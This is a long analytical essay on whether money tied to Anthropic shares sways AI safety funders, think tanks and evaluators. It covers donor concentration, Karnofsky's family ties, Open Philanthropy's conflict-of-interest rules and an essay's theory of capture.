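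If the prospect of a job softens criticism, people who later join Anthropic should have been gentler about it beforehand than colleagues who don't leave. But people who admire the company are also more likely to apply, so this pattern would prove little unless someone's tone changed when a job became a possibility. Sharp criticism can also get a critic hired. Researchers have measured how job moves affect judgement in other fields, such as finance and lobbying, where they had far better records.

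A funder's own shares can also influence the people who decide its grants. Good Ventures has held shares in Anthropic, so a fall in the company's value could leave Good Ventures with less to give away. Even a funder that cared only about good causes would then have some reason to want Anthropic to do well. Tallinn has been open about his policy, which is roughly to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he can give more as his wealth grows. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on the same forums, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he feared it would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour.

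If a funder's Anthropic shares drove its grants, it would be harder on work that threatens Anthropic than on work that threatens Anthropic's rivals, and its decisions might change after it bought or sold shares. Tallinn's money reached PauseAI US despite his shares. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide to donors in the field, also lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. All of these would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

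Commenters on Carlsmith's post announcing his move to Anthropic argued about equity. One doubted that anyone whose judgement money could sway was right for such a job. Another replied that even honourable people rationalize when the facts are ambiguous, which is why society prefers powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest. The reply fits AI policy well, because a grantmaker who rejects a pause campaign may wait decades to learn whether it would have helped.

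### Explanations that need no pressure

A shared belief in careful AI companies could explain a group's grant and its policy position, as well as its ties to Anthropic. One person with that belief starts a group that works with companies, and another funds it. Without the grant the group might close, but its founder would still hold the same opinion. One could test this by comparing the group with people who rate the dangers of AI similarly but have never needed the funder, such as tenured professors. If they reach the same policy positions, the money has probably had little effect on the group's position.

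A researcher's sincere belief in a policy position doesn't always rule out money as a cause, because the funder may have helped to spread that belief. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, whose online courses on AI safety have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in the field. A researcher who was introduced to the subject by one of these programmes can be sincere and still think differently because of a grant made years earlier. That isn't corruption by any ordinary standard, since all teaching changes minds.

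A group may also ask for less than it wants because it expects the smaller request to succeed. The forum post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* adds a non-tactical reason for moderation. A moderate who makes a specific request can see whether people act on it, and learns from them along the way. A radical is easier to fool because listeners can profess agreement and then do nothing. The post concedes that moderates have had trouble with this too.

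If a group would be moderate under any funder, similar moderation should appear in groups that never sought Open Philanthropy's money, and it should apply to Google as much as to Anthropic. From outside, this moderation can look just like self-censorship, because in both cases people say less than they believe. The difference is whether they hold back to persuade lawmakers or to please their funder, which outsiders can see only when the two want different things. Public alarm about AI jumped in September 2026. If lawmakers then became more open to stronger demands, a group that had been holding back for them should have started asking for more, while one holding back for its funder would have waited to see what the funder thought.

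### The Moloch essay

In March 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum combined several of these routes into a theory of capture. The essayist borrowed the name Moloch from the blogger Scott Alexander, who uses it for competitive traps in which everyone acts sensibly but the result is bad for all. The essayist admitted that the name was an imperfect fit because effective altruists mostly cooperate.

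All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their fortunes, which Transformer put at $37.8 billion in total if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expected the money to benefit groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, and thought PauseAI was unlikely to get much.

The essayist argued that effective altruists decided AI safety was a top priority, so some went to work at AI companies. A few of those companies became enormously valuable, and their employees are now rich enough to fund the organizations that evaluate the companies. The donors could sway those organizations without coordinating or agreeing on everything, as long as they lean the same way. They probably will, because they share friends, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic.

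An obvious reply is that this community is paying for what it believes in. The essayist called the step from many donors' separate preferences to capture of the whole system the weakest part of the argument, and tried to strengthen it with a definition. Capture begins when the funding relationship weakens a recipient's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder's interests, whether or not the recipient is currently using that capacity. For example, a drug company that funds the institute testing its drugs has a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest.

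The essayist then made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, meaning more than about 40 percent.
- Groups whose published work recommends binding limits on the most advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

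The essayist would admit being wrong if, after five years, the groups got more than half their funding from outside the industry and their findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The essayist deserves credit for naming numbers, but they are hard to apply. The Good Ventures fortune comes from Facebook and includes Anthropic shares, so the outcome of the first prediction could depend on how one classifies a single donor. The thresholds also leave a gap, because the prediction would be neither confirmed nor refuted if Anthropic money and OpenAI money each ended up at 30 percent. The *AI safety funder bulletin* expected the OpenAI Foundation to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after nothing in 2025.

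The second prediction is hard to test on small groups, because one generous donor can double the budget of a group the size of PauseAI US. If METR grows slowly, its own funding rules might be the reason. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter than that. If it falls behind, that will show how much growth it gave up to stay independent.

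A deeper problem is that all three predictions are about where money goes. All three could come true just because of which groups funders choose to support, even if each group remained as free to criticize Anthropic as before. The refutation also depends on something outside the groups' control, because Congress could ignore even devastating findings that they published.

The definition holds up better than the predictions. Losing the capacity to report a danger can do harm even when there is no danger to report. An institute's clean report on a drug is reassuring only if the institute would have reported a danger. If it couldn't have, patients are relying on a worthless report, even if the drug is safe. The same is true every time an AI evaluator clears a model. This matters less for a think tank that drafts bills, because readers can judge much of a bill on its merits.

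The definition helps the pause campaigners less than it might seem to, though, because a group could be captured in the essayist's sense and still hold exactly the positions it would hold if independent. Its reassurances would deserve less trust, but its positions would not have softened.

As it stands, the claim of capture is also very hard to falsify. A group that publishes nothing damaging about Anthropic may have lost the capacity to do so or may have found nothing damaging, and even a group that does publish something may have a weakened capacity. Any dependence weakens that capacity a little. PauseAI, for example, would presumably hesitate before attacking its largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, although nobody looks to PauseAI to keep the institute in check. The essayist imagines effective altruists replying that they don't need this capacity because their most powerful members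 want good outcomes, and remarks that a captured system would give that answer, but a system that was not captured might give it too.

The essayist's claim could be tested with more concrete questions, such as whether a group could pay its staff for a year if its largest donor left, whether it may publish without the donor's consent, and what happened to the grants of groups that published something damaging to Anthropic. If most groups had reserves and the critics kept their funding, the claim would be false in any sense that matters.

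The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit would own no shares in Anthropic, but if its report lowered the company's share price, its donors would have less to give it the following year.

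## Financial records: dependence on one funder and on Anthropic's share price

How much a fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt a governance group depends on who funds the group and what those funders own. The simplest measure of dependence is the percentage of a group's income that comes from one funder. If a think tank gets 70 percent of its income from one foundation, or $700,000 of $1 million a year, most of its staff would probably lose their jobs if the foundation stopped giving.

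That number doesn't reflect how the rest of the income is divided. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the squares, and the same calculation works for donors. A think tank that gets 70, 20 and 10 percent of its income from three donors scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The score would be 1 with a single donor and 0.1 with ten equal donors.

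The sum can distinguish groups that look alike on the simpler measure. Two groups might each get 40 percent of their income from the same foundation. If one gets the rest from two donors at 30 percent each, it scores 0.34. If the other gets the rest from twelve donors at 5 percent each, it scores 0.19. Both would lose 40 percent of their income if the foundation left, but the second could offend any one of its other donors and risk only 5 percent.

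Both measures treat donors' decisions as independent. In AI safety, donors often take advice from the same people, because Coefficient advises other philanthropists as well as Good Ventures. If the 20 percent donor in the first example followed the advice of the 70 percent donor's programme officers, those officers would in effect control 90 percent of the think tank's income, and the score would rise to 0.82.

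### How much particular groups depend on Open Philanthropy

A funder's grants and a nonprofit's tax returns are public, but it is hard to work out from them what share of the nonprofit's income comes from that funder. The public copy of an American nonprofit's return gives its total income but usually omits its donors' names. A grant database gives the recipient and the amount, but a grant may cover several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI researchers at RAND, a large policy institute, belong to bigger institutions whose returns don't list their income separately.

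*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in an unsigned newsletter, reports that the Center for AI Safety, one of the accused groups, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. That figure may well be right, but it needs checking against the center's own returns because the article is careless with larger sums. It gives $336 million both as Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also describes a pledge of $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that amount, when it is more than a hundred times.

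The Tarbell Center, the journalism organization that Bass attacked, acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (Wise, 2026). For the Centre for the Governance of AI, there are grant records but no figure for Coefficient's share of its funding. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* reproduces a record of a $600,000 grant over three years, one of at least three grants to the centre in late 2024, but the site marks the entry as having failed its source check.

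| Group | Share of income from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures | Period | Source or other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Nearly half | 2022–23 | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| Tarbell Center (journalism) | Most | As of 2025 | Tarbell's own statement, in Wise |
| PauseAI US | Apparently none | 2024–25 | Elmore's statements about her funders |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Not established | – | At least three grants in late 2024, in Longterm Wiki |
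| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Not established | – | Open Philanthropy paid for its early cohorts |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Not established | – | Part of Georgetown University |
| RAND's AI work | Not established | – | Part of a larger institute |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (think tank) | Not established | – | – |
| Encode (advocacy group) | Not established | – | – |
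| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's group) | Not established | – | Had private donors before Open Philanthropy existed, in Campos and Schiff |

A group marked "not established" may still disclose its donors. Working out those shares would take several years of each group's accounts, because a single year can mislead. For example, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Coefficient then awarded it $36.6 million in November 2025. Single-year accounts could therefore suggest that Redwood got almost nothing from Coefficient in 2024 and almost all its money from Coefficient in 2025.

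Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for more than two years at that rate. A group with such reserves can risk displeasing its main donor for a while, so the collapse in Redwood's 2024 revenue is weaker evidence of fragility than the newsletter suggests. Reserves are therefore worth checking alongside income, and they are easier to find because they appear on the group's own return.

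Estimates for the whole field are also uncertain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Open Philanthropy's share of all tracked AI safety funding at 30 to 40 percent, counting $336 million from Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts Open Philanthropy's total at more than $580 million, though the two may define AI safety differently. If the higher figure is right and the newsletter counted everyone else's money correctly, the share would be between about 43 and 54 percent. A field-wide average can also combine groups that would close without Open Philanthropy with groups that have never received any of its money.

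Even exact shares of income would measure only what a group stands to lose. A group that gets half its income from Open Philanthropy would have the same accounts whether the funder chose it for its views or changed those views. The Center for AI Safety, despite its past reliance on Open Philanthropy, agreed in 2026 to deliver a statement calling for a global slowdown. It may have felt free to do so, or its finances may have changed since 2023.

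Grant databases also omit rejected applications, so they can't show whether pause campaigners did worse than applicants with equally good plans. They leave out the private finances of the people who judge applications, such as Karnofsky's exposure to Anthropic shares through his wife.

### Does nearly all the money come from Good Ventures?

Late in 2024, Habryka and Muehlhauser argued about how much Open Philanthropy's other donors matter. Habryka said Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influences. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own AI governance team. He said Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and that in the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to groups working on catastrophic risks. He also thought some groups might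 prefer donors with no connections to AI companies.

Habryka offered to bet on it, on terms that did not count a grant as Open Philanthropy's influence if another donor would have made it anyway. He was confident that Good Ventures would supply more than 90 percent of the 2024 total by this count. He conceded that the share could be substantially lower for AI governance, which he knew much less about.

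Muehlhauser did not want to spend more time on the argument, but pointed to a large project with several donors. Habryka estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting about $20 million a year into it, and credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million. Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year. He calculated that Open Philanthropy would need three projects of that size every year for other donors to reach 5 percent.

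Coefficient has since said it directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024. If Habryka was right about the $600 million, Good Ventures supplied about 86 percent of the total. Giving Open Philanthropy half the credit for the outside money, as Habryka did, raises that to 92 percent. His figure of 95 percent was therefore probably too high, though he might still have won his bet.

Good Ventures' share appears to have fallen in 2025, when other donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient. A press profile copied on Longterm Wiki says Moskovitz and Tuna gave more than $600 million that year. Those figures would put the couple's share at about 75 percent, but both are minimums, so the real share could be somewhat higher or lower.

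These totals cover every cause, including malaria and housing, so they can't confirm or refute what Muehlhauser said about AI governance. His team may have had a much more varied set of donors than the rest of Open Philanthropy. A record of who paid for each AI governance grant would show whether he was right.

A fall from 95 to 75 percent may also change less for applicants than it appears to. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors turn down most of what Open Philanthropy recommends to them. Good Ventures had also indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said such work could still get funding and that good proposals were scarcer than funds. Habryka disagreed. He believed that Good Ventures' preferences also affected how Open Philanthropy's staff judged applications, which would let Good Ventures influence grants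 that other donors pay for.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised only $124 million in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He therefore could not have given the sums Elmore said he gave to start the company. *Forbes* later estimated that his shares were worth $500 million, so she may have mistaken their value for the amount he invested.

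Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* article that describes Moskovitz as a former board observer, a role without a vote. According to the article, he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz has written that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which suggests Good Ventures. Berger has said that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. Bass's statement that Good Ventures owns them is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

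Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion rests on weaker evidence. Wise traces the available estimates to *Forbes*, which valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later wrote that it was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. The company raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and 0.8 percent of that is $7.72 billion, so Bass's figure matches the largest value *Forbes*'s estimate allows.

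The $500 million estimate is compatible with a 0.8 percent stake if it reflects the shares' value when the couple gave them away. A 0.8 percent stake would be worth $500 million if Anthropic were worth $62.5 billion, which is close to investors' valuation of the company in March 2025. If so, the stake's value grew about fifteenfold in little more than a year only because Anthropic's valuation did.

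Tax filings can't settle the matter. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $7.94 billion in total assets in June 2024, before the transfer. The latest return that Wise found shows $10.1 billion. It names hundreds of listed companies but groups private investments under general headings, and Anthropic does not appear by name. A $500 million gift of shares would not stand out either, because the foundation received large contributions in other years, including $1.9 billion in the year to June 2023.

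Bass also says that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Suppose the $10.1 billion included the stake at $500 million, and the other $9.6 billion has not changed since. At $7.7 billion, the stake would have been about 45 percent of the portfolio in September 2026, when Bass made the claim. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, so a 0.8 percent stake would have been worth $12 billion, or about 56 percent of the portfolio. Bass's claim may therefore have been wrong in September but correct by November. Both estimates are probably too high, because *Forbes* gave 0.8 percent as a maximum and Anthropic has issued new shares since.

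Good Ventures' tax return for the financial year ending in June 2027 may show whether it owns Anthropic shares. Its returns name the listed companies it holds shares in, so any Anthropic shares it owns then should appear. If none appear, Good Ventures may have sold them, or another nonprofit may own them.

If the couple's account is accurate, any gain from a higher Anthropic share price will go to the nonprofit that owns the shares, not to Moskovitz's household. The nonprofit and its advisers will then have more to give away. US law requires a private foundation to distribute roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year. On a $12 billion stake, that is $600 million, about what the couple gave to all causes in 2025. If the owner is Good Ventures, many AI governance groups would have reason to expect larger grants from a more valuable Anthropic.

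Changes in Anthropic's share price now involve large sums. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83 and a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the second day of trading. That 7 percent gain would add roughly $850 million to a $12 billion stake. But a shareholder with less than 1 percent can't steer the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the co-founders' own company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

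In a statement from the day of the listing, quoted by Matrice Jacobine, Moskovitz said "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." That counts against the idea that he stays quiet to protect his shares, and makes it seem less likely that he would punish a group for saying the same thing. However, a call for everyone to slow down is less threatening to Anthropic than a demand that Anthropic alone stop.

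### Other donors with AI shares

A group that replaced Good Ventures with another large donor could easily end up with another AI investor. Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round. The fund has given $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and its grantees include PauseAI US.

Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on how the ratings work, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The newsletter argues that this arrangement would be a problem whatever the scores. Readers should know about it, but the falling scores are some evidence that SaferAI can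 criticize a company in which its main funder invested.

Tallinn accepts that critics have a fair point about his investments. He has replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found venture capital without him. He also expects his philanthropy to be needed more if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares would do well. He spoke to Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he invested, and the risk of seeming to approve of the company made him hesitate.

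Tallinn said in 2025 that he was short of assets he could readily sell, and that cryptocurrency prices also affected how much he gave. Little of the money for his earlier grants, then, probably came from selling Anthropic shares. The listing could make his future giving depend more on Anthropic's share price. He also said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had similar policies of investing in AI to pay for safety work. He did not say which shares the institute owned, but if he is right, the institute, which is PauseAI's largest funder, may also benefit when AI companies do well.

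The collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, shows the risk of relying on a fortune tied to one business. It ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants in November 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. FTX's Anthropic shares later sold for $884 million, but the money went towards repaying its customers, Fortune (2025) reports. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all major donors to AI safety who also invested in Anthropic.

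Funders of AI safety research were also investing in AI companies before Anthropic existed. Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who was then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Wealthy people who take advanced AI seriously early on are likely both to fund research on its dangers and to see that it could make money. The fact that someone both donates and invests is therefore weak evidence that the donations are meant to protect the investment.

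METR has had more success than most in finding other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. It announced $71 million in new commitments for the six months to August 2026. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Wise points out that the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. It also needs their permission to test models before release. A donor's share of income does not measure this kind of dependence.

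### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have promised far more than any sum in the existing grant records. Their pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If the founders gave 1 percent of their pledge to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, nearly twice the $580 million that the Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes to Open Philanthropy.

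Anthropic's 5,300 employees may add much more, though many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff had about $370 billion in charitable assets. Donating 10 percent of that would provide $37 billion a year, which could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Her model covers every cause, so it is a poor guide to how much AI governance groups will get.

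TNW argues that outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so a sharp fall in AI shares would also shrink the budget for checking the companies. That is a reasonable worry about the coming years, but it overstates the dependence so far, because most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook shares. TNW also assumes that the new donors will choose to pay for scrutiny of the companies that made them rich.

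Berger's reply that Coefficient is not the Anthropic Foundation is more convincing for past grants than for future grants. At a public discussion in late July 2026, he said that Coefficient "might grow a lot" because of the expected money, but that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

If Good Ventures owns a stake close to $12 billion, Anthropic shares may already make up more than half of the foundation's assets, even before any Anthropic employees donate to Coefficient. The couple also have a personal fortune of about $10 billion, so Coefficient's main donors would still have money if Anthropic failed. But they would have much less to give, and groups planning for larger grants would have to cut back.

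Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to lean too heavily on any one funder, and he expects mid-sized donors to matter a great deal. Hundreds of Anthropic employees deciding separately would be less likely than a single foundation to drop a group all at once. But a fall in Anthropic's share price would make them all poorer at the same time, so a group could have many donors and a low concentration score and still depend on Anthropic.

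How quickly donors sell their shares will affect how long that dependence lasts. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with Class N stock, non-voting stock that otherwise carries the same rights as ordinary shares. Employees can give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors set money aside now and choose the charities later. A fund that keeps its Anthropic shares has more to grant when the price rises. If it sells them and invests elsewhere, the groups it supports lose that reason to care how Anthropic does.

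## Family ties and job moves between funders, think tanks and AI companies

Open Philanthropy had personal ties to the people who run Anthropic before the company existed. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

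### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

When OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy made a different proposal, in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that if very powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

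The write-up discloses the friendships but describes no step that kept Karnofsky or the two advisers out of the decision. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the organizations most worth getting close to, and it consulted advisers again about the grant. It did not name them, so it may have asked people other than Amodei and Christiano. It also counted the existing relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would help the two organizations communicate.

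This is good evidence that friends and future in-laws were on both sides of a very large grant, but weaker evidence that money explains the funder's friendliness to AI companies. Four years before anyone could own a share in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had put in writing its belief in working closely with such companies, though Karnofsky's housemates may have helped persuade him of it.

In the write-up, Open Philanthropy also said it was often hesitant to supply too much of any one organization's budget. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget, but less comfortable with its share of other grantees' budgets in the same field.

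### Karnofsky's marriage and his move to Carnegie

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. By then, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, so the head of the largest funder of AI safety work was now the husband of an AI company's president.

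In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer did much grantmaking and that continuing confusion about this was a significant problem. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role, especially because of his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for now.

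In a comment under that announcement, evidently by Moskovitz, Daniela Amodei is thanked for bringing Karnofsky to his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna, some fourteen years earlier, by "luring him to San Francisco". The comment also credits Karnofsky with steering the couple's giving towards AI, which other advisers would probably not have mentioned. Anthropic's president therefore helped introduce the donors to the adviser who interested them in AI risk, about a decade before her company existed. The funder never dealt with the Amodeis as strangers, although nobody could have planned the introduction as a way to capture a funder.

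Another commenter thought the move to Carnegie made the conflict more alarming, because Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI, and asked whether he would do anything about it.

Karnofsky answered that his wife had no plans to sell or give away all her shares. He said the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how the company was run. He also thought giving them up would make little difference to his conflict of interest, since nobody would consider him impartial about a company his wife led. He pointed out that the Carnegie job gave him no authority over grants, and said readers would have to decide how much to discount his arguments.

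The size of the stake matters, even though Karnofsky is right that selling the shares would not make him impartial. The seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares. At the offer price, the pledged shares are worth $112 billion and the rest about $28 billion, or about $4 billion each if the co-founders hold equal amounts. A halt to AI development that halved Anthropic's share price would then cost the Karnofsky household about $2 billion, even after it had kept its pledge.

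Karnofsky also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. He wanted regulation stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. But whether a policy hurts Anthropic depends on what would happen without it. A law requiring safeguards might cost the company a little compared with no law, but save it a great deal if the alternative were an international treaty to stop training new models.

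Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but he updated his LinkedIn profile. Mathews and Goldman found that he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. His wife, Anthropic's president, has since also become chair of its board, according to the company's share-offering documents.

Karnofsky worked on much the same project at the funder, the think tank and the company, namely how to spot dangerous abilities early and have safeguards ready in time, so his views didn't change to suit each new employer. But his relationship with Daniela Amodei began before that project, so nobody can compare his views on AI companies before and after the relationship began to see whether it influenced them.

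### How the conflict-of-interest policy works

Open Philanthropy had rules for such cases and kept them under its new name. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict as an actual or perceived clash between someone's private interests and their official duties. The version Open Philanthropy published in 2025 gave examples, such as an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, or an employee who investigates a grant to a friend.

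The strictest rules apply to grant investigators, the staff who examine applications and recommend grants:

1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially. They must update it at least once a year.
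2. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organization's leaders and sometimes the investigator.
3. The legal team decides what to recommend. For a mild conflict, the investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant. For a more serious one, an independent reviewer may also assess the application, or the investigator may have to withdraw from it completely.
4. When an investigation or renewal begins, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and about any steps the legal team has required.

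No relationship automatically leads to recusal. The legal team weighs how intense the conflict is, how biased or unfair the decision might be or look, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The availability of another reviewer matters because the field has very few grantmakers, and many of them know the same people.

Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information. They must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. Failing to disclose a conflict can count against an employee's performance, but disclosing too much never does.

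The public sees almost none of this because Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing relationships in its grant write-ups in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and deleted most of the old disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of them had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few where people had already discussed the relationship publicly or where readers needed it to understand the grant. The policy also argues that refusing every grant with a personal connection would lose it some of the best opportunities.

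The privacy argument is reasonable, since a junior employee's romantic relationships are nobody else's business. But the change removed the record outsiders would need to check whether the policy works. They now can't count how often investigators had friends at the organizations they funded, or how often the legal team made them withdraw. Publishing yearly totals without names would mostly solve this problem with little loss of privacy.

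### Ties that the policy can't remove

Neither version of the policy mentions ties to a company that an applicant wants to restrain, which are the ties the pause campaigners complain about. The published examples all concern people who deal directly with the funder, by taking its grants, selling it services or applying for its jobs. Suppose a grant investigator's brother works at Anthropic, and PauseAI US applies for money. The brother has no connection to PauseAI US, but he would lose if it achieved its goals. The investigator could still list him, because the policy also asks for any other interest that might create a conflict, and a careful legal team might bring in a second reviewer.

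The list includes past employers but not those an investigator hopes to work for. A rule covering prospective employers would be hard to write, since almost anyone in the field might one day apply to Anthropic. Some employers make staff wait before joining a company they have dealt with, but the published policy has no waiting period.

Recusal also offers little protection when the person with the conflict has shaped everyone else's thinking. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* credits him with doing far more than anyone else to establish the organisation's culture and institutional views, and with recruiting and training a generation of its leaders. If Karnofsky had withdrawn from every decision that touched Anthropic, people he had hired and trained would have made those decisions. Their judgement was not independent of his, though they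 may well have been right to trust it.

Luke Muehlhauser's case is less well known and bears more directly on governance groups. In 2023 he was both Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy and one of Anthropic's four directors, according to Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. A spokesperson said he had no financial interest in the company. But directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company they serve, so for a time the person who handled grants to groups that propose rules for AI companies owed that duty to one of those companies. He has since left the board. His board seat doesn't refute his later defence of Open Philanthropy against Habryka and others, but readers of that exchange should know about it.

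Coefficient Giving now discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, partly because of this duty of loyalty. A board seat at a company like Anthropic would fall under the general provisions on conflicts of interest.

Jason Matheny also linked the think tanks to Anthropic. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then worked in the Biden White House before becoming head of RAND. Politico described the center as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy, although the center's spokesperson said only that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts. Matheny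 has since left the trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Matheny's policy advice doesn't fit the accusation very well. In 2023 he recommended that Congress require licences for developers of advanced AI. His colleague Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff in April, the month RAND received its AI grant. Two months later Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". So people at a think tank with Open Philanthropy money, led by a man about to become an Anthropic trustee, were promoting a rule that an Anthropic co-founder publicly opposed. Critics replied that licences would protect the big companies from competition whatever Clark said. But licensing is still a stronger demand than transparency, because a government can refuse to grant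 a licence.

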